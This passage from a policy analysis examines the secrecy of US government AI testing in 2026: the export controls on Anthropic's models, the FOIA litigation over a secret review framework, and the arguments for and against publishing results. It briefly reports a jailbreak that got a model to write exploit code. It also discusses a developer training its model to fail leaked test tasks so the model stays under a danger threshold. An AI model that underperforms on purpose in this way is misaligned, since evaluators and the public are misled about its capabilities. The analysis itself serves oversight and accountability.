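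Both documents help testers and developers do their work, and outside researchers could use the uplift guide to judge whether a developer had designed a study well. But guidance on methods does not include a particular model's results, so it cannot replace the reports that CAISI stopped issuing. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That was true of its assessments of American models, but not of everything it produced.

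Some results on Chinese models still came out after the order, such as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but no new CAISI report on an American model seems to have appeared by early December.

### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

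On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons for blocking foreign access. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an unnamed official said that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic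 to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

These reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak could give a foreign intelligence service hacking abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

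The evidence came first from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit. If this comparison is fair, the controls did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used one of the other models. But the comparison covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the technique was harmless.

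Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he refused to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his office had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department handled assessments, and cited CAISI.

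CAISI's findings might therefore show whether the decision was justified. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its work had little influence on the outcome. Only Anthropic has publicly described the centre's verdict, writing that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

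The government may have restricted Fable 5 after its own experts had found the safeguards excellent. CAISI may instead have reached its view later, during the negotiations, or it may have admired the safeguards but been alarmed by what Mythos 5 could do without them. A short public statement from CAISI with the dates, the versions tested and the main results would have shown which was true.

### The legal basis for the controls

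Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June.

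Lutnick cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations also let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Both choices were unusual. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before. The military intelligence rule is tied to named countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners from every country, including allies.

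Whether using a model counts as an export is also disputed. Customers of Fable 5 send it questions over the internet and receive answers, but not the model itself. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Kessler's office treated remote access to software as outside export controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

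The department could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its replies to a great many questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat ordinary use of a model more strictly because customers could distill it.

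Kessler told the committee that officials from other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Four House members from both parties had already asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) how this fitted with the Act's requirements for consultation and public notice. No court appears to have decided the question.

### How the government chose trusted partners

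On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed a group of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He listed them in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Only Anthropic described the group in general terms, as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

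Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place to allow "certain trusted partners" access, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. A letter stating what the department had tested would have helped other developers understand how to avoid the same treatment.

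On the same day, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with the government. OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step towards wider release. GPT-5.6 became generally available about two weeks later, on 9 July.

Both selections predate the framework, but they show how its provision for trusted partners might work. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A security company that gets a powerful new model two weeks before its competitors can find flaws in its clients' software first, and may win business by doing so. A competitor left off the list has no published standard to cite in arguing that it should have been included. Ropes & Gray warned that the scheme could create a privileged tier of companies in this way.

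The government lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Less than a month earlier, the order had disclaimed any authority to create a licensing system, which would provide that kind of approval.

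Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route set out in the order. The August framework is voluntary in that no rule compels a developer to join, but any developer thinking of refusing has to consider that Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its newest public model.

Anthropic promised more cooperation when the controls ended. It offered officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. It also called for rules that would apply equally to all developers through a transparent process. Its commitments would give the government considerably more information, but they do not include publishing the government's findings.

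### What recourse a company or the public had

Under the June letter, Anthropic could apply for licences, negotiate or go to court. It chose to negotiate, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. Negotiation worked fairly quickly, but the company had to change its product to satisfy concerns whose basis the public still cannot examine.

Anthropic did win a separate case against the government. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation on 27 August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The ruling shows that courts can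 question national security claims, but it came about six months after the designation. A developer that loses access to its customers for a few weeks could be harmed long before it wins in court.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable 5. It challenged the export controls in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The case could have forced the department to explain its legal reasoning, and perhaps its evidence. But the controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide, and no ruling seems to have been reported.

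Members of the public with no contract to protect had fewer options. The order gives them no enforceable rights, and a company-specific letter is private unless somebody leaks it. They could request the records under FOIA, which led to a lawsuit over the August framework, or ask their representatives to question officials.

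## Obtaining test records from an agency

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and a court can order the agency to release them. The public has no equivalent right to a company's files. A developer's test records usually reach outsiders only if the developer publishes them, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains them, or a regulator demands them. The public may still not see records obtained through a lawsuit or by a regulator, because judges often seal commercial documents and federal law exempts from FOIA material the Federal Trade Commission demands from companies in its investigations.

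FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and still controls, so access can depend on how a test was run. If CAISI ran 40 hacking tasks on its own computers and kept the logs, anyone could request them. If its staff only read the results on a developer's screen, there would probably be nothing to request except their notes. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), when it refused access to the raw data from a diabetes study. The government had paid for the study, but private researchers held the data and no agency had ever obtained it.

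Some White House offices count as agencies under FOIA, but the president's personal staff and bodies that only advise him do not. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the August framework, treats the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as agencies. ONCD seems to accept that it is one, since it proposed its own FOIA rules in the Federal Register (2026) in March. If CAISI's staff report informally to an office FOIA doesn't cover, requesters couldn't use FOIA to get records that only that office keeps, but they could still request CAISI's own copies.

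### How a request works

A requester has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them but does not have to give a reason. Someone who wanted CAISI's report on the 40 hacking tasks would write to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. FOIA gives access only to existing records, so if nobody at CAISI had calculated a confidence interval, the agency would not have to calculate one.

The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. In a 2013 case about the Federal Election Commission, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that by this deadline the agency must gather the records and tell the requester which ones it will release, not just acknowledge the request. If the agency misses the deadline, the requester can sue immediately. Many agencies miss it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*,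 people made a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, the backlog was the largest ever, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

Journalists and others whose main activity is informing the public can ask for expedited processing if the matter is urgent. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it. Expedited processing moves the request up the queue but does not change what the agency may withhold.

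Agency staff must then make a reasonable search, which can include emails and messages as well as formal documents. They may withhold information that falls under one of nine exemptions. Since 2016, they can do so only if they also foresee actual harm from releasing it or another law forbids the release.

If only part of a record is exempt, the agency has to delete that part and release the rest, unless the two are "inextricably intertwined". The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado restated this test in a recent FOIA case. The agency might therefore release the report on the 40 tasks with the tasks blacked out and the score visible.

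A requester who disagrees with a timely refusal has to appeal within the agency before going to court. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency has to justify each deletion. It normally does so in a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), which lists the withheld records with the exemption and the reason for each. The judge can also read the records privately, which matters because the requester has to argue against the deletions without knowing what was deleted.

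### The exemptions that matter most for AI tests

Four of the nine exemptions are likely to come up in a request about AI testing.

| Exemption | What it protects | What it might cover in the 40-task example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The tasks and the pass mark, if an official classified them |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | A software flaw that a company reported under a cybersecurity law |
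| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | The developer's notes on how its safeguards work |
| 5 | Internal advice and legally privileged documents | A staff memo arguing over whether the model is dangerous |

Under Exemption 1, a judge can check whether officials followed the classification rules, but courts give great weight to the officials' predictions of harm from disclosure. The National Security Agency's secret threshold for covered frontier models would therefore be very hard to obtain.

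Exemption 3 gives the NSA a second defence, because a 1959 statute protects information about its activities whether or not the information is classified. A different law lets a federal laboratory that works with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement withhold certain commercially valuable results for up to five years, even if the laboratory's own staff produced them. If CAISI's testing agreements take this form, some of its scores could be exempt. The Department of Justice lists statutes that qualify for Exemption 3 and notes that courts have occasionally disagreed about whether a particular statute qualifies.

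Exemption 5 covers documents that an agency could withhold from an opponent in ordinary litigation. These include documents covered by the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice officials receive before they make a decision, but not rules the agency has adopted and applies. A draft evaluation could therefore be exempt while the final version is not.

### *Argus Leader* and confidential business information

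The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps every year. Under a 1974 test, the government generally had to show that releasing such figures would substantially harm a company's competitive position. The Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether an assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, argued for still requiring genuine commercial harm.

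An AI developer can meet the majority's test fairly easily. It keeps its unreleased models and training methods private, and a testing agreement with a nondisclosure clause is an assurance of privacy. But the ruling may have changed less for AI tests than for other records, because developers submit their models voluntarily. Since 1992, the appeals court in Washington had treated voluntarily submitted information as confidential if the company did not normally release it.

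The Supreme Court did not apply the 2016 rule on foreseeable harm in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request predated it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York did apply the rule, and required a showing that release would foreseeably harm the company's commercial interests. The decision restored part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* had removed.

Exemption 4 is also limited to information obtained from outside the government. A score that CAISI measured itself does not obviously qualify, although an agency can withhold its own words if they would reveal a company's secrets. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold Boeing's technical submissions on the 737 MAX, along with agency comments that would have disclosed their contents. By that reasoning, CAISI could probably black out a description of how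 a safeguard works, but it would have a harder time withholding a score like "24 out of 40" from a final, unclassified report.

### The request for the August framework

On 7 August 2026, four days after a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office that had handled the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Protect Democracy also requested the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July for the government and companies to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

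The request did not cover any test results, and Protect Democracy did not send it to CAISI. The complaint also expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The case is therefore about the rules for government testing and who takes part in it, and even a complete victory would not release any test scores.

Protect Democracy asked all four agencies to expedite the request. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) partly supports that explanation, listing a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year. But the office processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13, so the backlog was shrinking quickly. The Treasury and the export control office did not answer the request for expedition within ten days. OSTP wanted the request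 delivered by other means, and Protect Democracy resent it on 25 August.

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. For requests received on 7 August, the ordinary deadline of 20 working days fell on 4 September, but the organisation could sue earlier because it was challenging the agencies' failure to expedite. Its claim that they had also unlawfully failed to produce the records was premature on that day. Its case against OSTP was weaker still because the time limit there had restarted a week earlier.

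Protect Democracy also asked the judge for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is undecided. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and release the records by 30 September, when the liability protections that GOLD EAGLE depends on were due to expire unless Congress renewed them. Protect Democracy argued that California's legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and that new models were already passing through the secret review.

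The last argument is probably the best, because it does not depend on a single deadline. The rules for reviewing a model are of little use to a company or a voter if the agency releases them after the next two models have replaced it. But an injunction could only have made the agencies answer sooner, and they could still have claimed exemptions.

### The 132 pages and the 60 pages

The government released 132 pages within two weeks, and Protect Democracy had shared them with Marcus by 15 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that grey redactions covered almost all of the text. Marcus could tell that Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but very little else.

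News reports in November described 60 other pages that the government had withheld in full. This is consistent with the release of the 132-page file, which is labelled as OSTP's first production and came out around the time the parties were narrowing the request. The 60 pages are the records the government matched to the narrower request, and it sent a letter about them on behalf of all four agencies.

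The parties set out the narrower request in a joint status report to the court on 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Protect Democracy now wanted the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records given to AI companies that disclosed GOLD EAGLE's terms, and records identifying the legal authority for both schemes. It dropped its broader request covering every company that had joined the framework or officials had considered for it.

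ONCD replied on 30 October. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all in full, claiming that it could not separate any part for release. The accompanying Vaughn index divides the records as follows.

| Records | Length and dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 pages, 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 pages, 24 May 2026 | 5 |
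| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners cleared for early access: emails and one Commerce Department letter | 46 pages, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Either no such record exists or the search missed it. Protect Democracy could ask the court to examine the search.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to release the documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The refusal may not have breached that agreement. In mid-September Protect Democracy's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that she expected to agree a production schedule. Under such a schedule, an agency normally commits to answering by set dates but keeps the right to claim exemptions.

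### How strong the government's claims are

The government's case for withholding records seems weakest for the framework itself. Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmarking process, and The Next Web reported in August that the framework was not classified. White House staff had also shown the text to several AI companies. If the whole document had been classified then, everyone who saw it would have needed a security clearance.

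Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part and considers each document separately. The 31 July version may also contain classified details that the companies never saw. Those details would justify redactions, but probably not withholding all seven pages. Some passages presumably repeat parts of the public order, such as the 30 days of government access, and releasing those seems unlikely to harm national security.

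The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects "cyber threat indicators", such as evidence of an attack or a flaw in a program, and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Rules that officials wrote for reviewing AI models do not appear to be either, though a passage describing a flaw that a company had reported might qualify.

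The deliberative process privilege under Exemption 5 should not cover the document if it is the final framework. If it is only a draft, the agencies have not accounted for the final text, which the White House official said was complete by the deadline.

The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the State Department to release a presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely among agencies. She would not let the privilege protect what amounted to secret law. The August framework reached a wider audience than that directive, since the White House discussed it with private companies.

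The Exemption 5 claim for the draft executive order is much stronger. Lawyers and officials wrote the draft nine days before Trump signed the final version, and Exemption 5 typically protects such drafts. But the government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the agencies had written a final memo on that authority, it should have been on the list.

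The messages naming trusted partners fall in between. The government argues that the names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to ONCD. Companies usually keep such lists private, so Exemption 4 fits them well after *Argus Leader*. But the messages record whom the government approved rather than whom the developer sells to. A judge could find that the names reveal the list, as the appeals court did with the comments on Boeing's documents, and still order the release of any criteria in the messages.

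Even a complete refusal reveals some information. The index is more informative than OSTP's 132 pages. It lists the framework's title, date and length, and shows that officials were still sending developers the names of approved partners in mid-September, more than three months after the order.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none seems to have been reported by early December. The latest court filing mentioned in news reports is the joint status report of 15 September. If the dispute goes to a decision, the judge could read the whole framework, which is seven pages long. According to Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have urged the White House to publish the framework without waiting for a court.

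### Requests in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments. UK AISI is part of the science department, so anyone in the world can request its records from that department. The department has 20 working days to answer, but can take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. It can refuse if finding the records would cost more than £600, which counts as 24 hours of work under the rules.

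Under the main commercial exemption in British law, a department can normally withhold information only if it shows that release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests and that this harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The American Exemption 4 has no such balancing test. A requester in Britain could therefore argue that customers need to know about a dangerous fault, but that argument would carry little weight in the United States once a court had found the information exempt.

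Other British exemptions are stricter. The department does not have to weigh the public interest before withholding information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so this exemption could cover some of UK AISI's cyber work. Information that a developer supplied in confidence is also exempt if releasing it would give the developer grounds to sue. UK AISI's own scores are less likely to qualify, because the institute did not obtain them from anyone else. The department can also withhold information about joint tests with CAISI if releasing it would damage relations with the United States.

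UK AISI already publishes many of its results, so a request might be most useful for obtaining its agreements with developers. These would show whether a company can correct a draft report or block its publication. If the department refused the request, the requester could ask it to review the decision, then complain to the information regulator and finally appeal to a tribunal.

Under the EU's access rules (Regulation 1049/2001), any EU citizen or resident can request documents held by the European Commission, including those of its AI Office. The Commission has 15 working days to reply, which it can extend by another 15. It must refuse if release would undermine public security. The same applies if release would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If the Commission refuses a request twice, the requester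 can go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

These rules could matter because the AI Act makes developers give the AI Office documents that American agencies may never receive. A requester could ask for a developer's full safety and security report, although the Act's confidentiality rules would give the Commission reasons to refuse. Drug regulation offers an encouraging precedent. In *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's highest court upheld the release of a clinical study report that a company had submitted to get its medicine approved. The court rejected a general presumption that such reports are confidential, so the company had to show how releasing particular passages would harm it. AI developers also test their own products and give the results to a public authority, but details of a successful attack on a model could help criminals.

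California went the other way with SB 53, which exempts developers' risk reports from its public records law altogether.

### Questions from legislators

Legislators can ask for explanations, which FOIA cannot provide. The Associated Press dated Congress's questions about CAISI's missing reports to August 2026, but Senator Ted Budd had written to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd, a North Carolina Republican, called for publication to resume, so the concern extended beyond the president's opponents.

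The August letter was narrower than the AP's description suggests. Khanna (2026), a House Democrat from California, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August about CAISI's lack of a permanent director and its silence on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he cited reporting that CAISI had left these findings out of its latest evaluations, and asked for answers by 1 September. His complaint is important to understanding the halt because CAISI was still publishing work on Chinese models in the summer, but apparently without covering a subject that the administration had specifically told it to study.

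On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials to ask about the government's restrictions on access to advanced models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The senators warned that sudden restrictions from a "black-box" process could drive customers towards Chinese models.

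None of these letters had legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only with the support of its chair or a majority, and the Democrats who wrote in August were in the minority in both chambers. A 1928 statute lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or five members of its Senate counterpart, demand information from an agency. A 2023 Supreme Court case on whether members can enforce that right in court ended without a ruling. The letters may have received private answers, but in November ABC News was still carrying the AP's account of the halt.

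FOIA's exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold information from Congress, though government lawyers read this rule as covering only committees, not individual members. Officials can also give members classified briefings. These can provide accountability with very little transparency, because members can question the people who ran a test and learn its results but generally cannot tell voters what they heard.

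Auditors can make some of that information public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has a legal right to most agency records and publishes most of its reports. The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* describes House Democrats asking the GAO to examine the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after that agency lost nearly a third of its staff. The GAO could similarly count CAISI's evaluations, check whether managers had changed any findings, and report the results without revealing a developer's secrets.

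In Britain, parliamentary committees can question the ministers responsible for UK AISI and ask its officials for evidence. The National Audit Office can inspect the science department's records and report to Parliament on how well the department spends its money, but not on whether ministers chose the right policy. An audit could therefore examine whether UK AISI runs its tests efficiently, but could not settle whether it should publish more of them.

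## Reasons for keeping tests secret, and the replies

When the US government refused to release the August 2026 framework, it claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny. American classification rules use the terms "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage". "Grave damage" is not one of them, so the phrase does not show how sensitive officials think the records are. Officials have not publicly explained what the damage would be.

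The general case for keeping AI tests secret consists of five arguments, each of which applies to only some of the six kinds of information.

### Results could help attackers

A report on a dangerous capability may contain information that attackers lack. Attackers will read it, and they may be able to use it before defenders have repaired their systems. If all three premises hold, publication gives criminals a head start and endangers people who had no say in it.

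This is a good argument for withholding detailed methods, such as a working jailbreak or the steps for exploiting an unrepaired flaw. It also applies to some results, because a criminal could use a table showing whose safeguards fail most often to decide where to begin. It gives little reason to withhold the rules, the participants, the terms of access or the decisions.

Publishing most scores does not help attackers. Knowing that a model solved 24 of 40 hacking tasks does not teach anyone to hack, and an attacker can try the model once it is on sale. Published scores can also help defenders. UK AISI's Zero Energy results, for example, gave British organisations a specific reason to revisit their risk assessments.

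The premise about timing is stronger. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that the United States and its allies are "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported. He was describing policy in general, but the same reasoning would justify withholding a finding only until the people at risk have had a chance to act on it. If new flaws keep appearing faster than companies can fix the old ones, an agency could always find a reason for another delay, unless the delay has a fixed end date.

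### Published tests stop working

Models learn from public text, so a published test question may end up in the next model's training data. A developer could also train on the questions deliberately. Good tests take months to build, so an agency that publishes its tasks may soon have no reliable ones left.

Suppose that 10 of the 40 hacking tasks leak. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would normally solve about 24 of the 40, including six of the leaked ten. If it has learned the answers, it solves all ten, and its total rises to 28, or 70 per cent, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. An error in the other direction is worse, because a dangerous model could escape the extra monitoring. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold of 20 could train its model to fail the ten leaked tasks, which would lower its total to 18, or 45 per cent, without making it any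 less dangerous.

The argument for secrecy applies to what a developer could practise on, such as the tasks, the solutions and the finer points of scoring. Some people would also keep the pass mark secret, because a developer who knows it can aim just below it. But aiming is difficult without the tasks, and developers such as Anthropic already publish their own thresholds.

An agency can keep a test secret and still publish results. Scale AI released scores from DualChem, its chemistry test, and kept the questions private. UK AISI published the starting instructions for five of its 100 supply-chain scenarios. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

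Outsiders cannot check whether secret tasks are any good, so they have to trust the agency's description of them.

### Developers share models only if their secrets are safe

Government testers want access that no American law requires developers to give, such as a version of the model without safeguards or a view of its raw reasoning. Developers may refuse if they expect publication to cost them money. A secret test is better than no test, since the agency can at least warn the developer and other officials. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes confidentiality and intellectual property protections as "critical" to developers who want to stop an unreleased model from spreading further.

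The terms of access and the methods can contain trade secrets, such as a description of how a filter works. Before release, even the model's name may be a secret. Once the product is on sale, the agency's own score is not a trade secret, though a bad one may embarrass the company.

There is some evidence on whether developers would refuse to cooperate if results were published. The American institute published reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and both companies kept working with it and later renegotiated their agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, about a month before the White House stopped the centre's reports. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) quotes Chris Fall, then the centre's director, saying that the new agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest".

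OpenAI, whose o1 model the institute had already written about publicly, went further and lobbied for the centre. In June 2026 the company was talking to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy blueprint OpenAI had just released, argues that voluntary commitments are no longer enough and calls for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities.

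In Britain, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, only weeks after the institute's critical report on GPT-6 Astra.

This evidence has limits. CAISI had published almost nothing about American models since 2024, so the companies that signed in May 2026 could reasonably have expected their results to stay unpublished. A developer unhappy about publicity might also stay in the scheme but offer less, such as a shorter period of access, without outsiders knowing. Small developers may be more easily scared off than OpenAI.

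There is no sign that UK AISI's practice of publishing led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 or caused the 17-day gap after the White House's request. The evidence supports protecting particular secrets, but it gives little support to the claim that developers will stop cooperating with an agency that publishes its scores.

### Results reveal what an agency knows

Test results show what an agency can detect and, to a careful reader, what it has missed. A rival state could use this information to hide the abilities of its own models, or to decide which American model is most worth stealing. Intelligence agencies often add the "mosaic" argument that individually harmless facts can reveal a great deal when an expert combines them.

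This argument applies more widely than the other four. It can cover results, methods, the rule that sets a classified threshold, and even who took part, if the participants include intelligence staff. It is most convincing for unreleased models and for gaps in the testing. If an agency admits that it cannot measure some form of attack, its rivals learn what to work on.

The argument for keeping tests secret from foreign rivals is much less convincing when they can test the model themselves. Foreign governments can buy access to a released American model, directly or through someone else, and can download an open-weight one.

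American practice also fits the argument badly. CAISI has been most willing to publish about Chinese models, and those reports show Beijing what American testers can measure. According to Khanna's letter to the Commerce Secretary, CAISI and UK AISI disclosed in July 2026, after the halt, that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. Senator Ted Budd sees such reports as an advantage for the United States. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he credits CAISI's work on DeepSeek with helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also worries about adversaries stealing American technology, and he asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

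A defender of secrecy could reply that reports on Chinese models don't reveal weaknesses in American products. That is true, but the concern is then about protecting American models rather than hiding what the agency knows.

### A published pass could look like a guarantee

One argument for secrecy is that safety tests cover only some risks, and most people will read only the verdict. Companies will advertise the verdict, and customers may then skip precautions they would otherwise take. On this view, an agency should not disclose its results or any decision that sounds like approval.

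Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press an example of how a passing result can mislead. Older methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. Kapoor's remedy is to examine every step the agent took, which suggests that an agency should publish more about its methods rather than less about its results.

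The same Associated Press story compares AI with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the data, and few buyers think a good rating means a car can't kill them. The comparison is imperfect because most people understand car crashes better than hacking tests, but it shows that the public can get used to limited ratings.

Secrecy does not prevent false confidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in September that the company had submitted Astra for government review, and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Customers therefore learned that a review had happened but not what its limits were. A short report that clearly listed what the agency did not test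 would have given them less reason for false confidence.

### An invented report

Suppose an agency finishes testing a model on the 40 hacking tasks and prepares a report to release the day the model goes on sale. An official marks each entry "publish" if it will appear in full that day, "delay" if it will appear later, "redact" if only part of it will appear, or "withhold" if only a line describing the missing material will appear.

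| Entry in the draft | Kind of information | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
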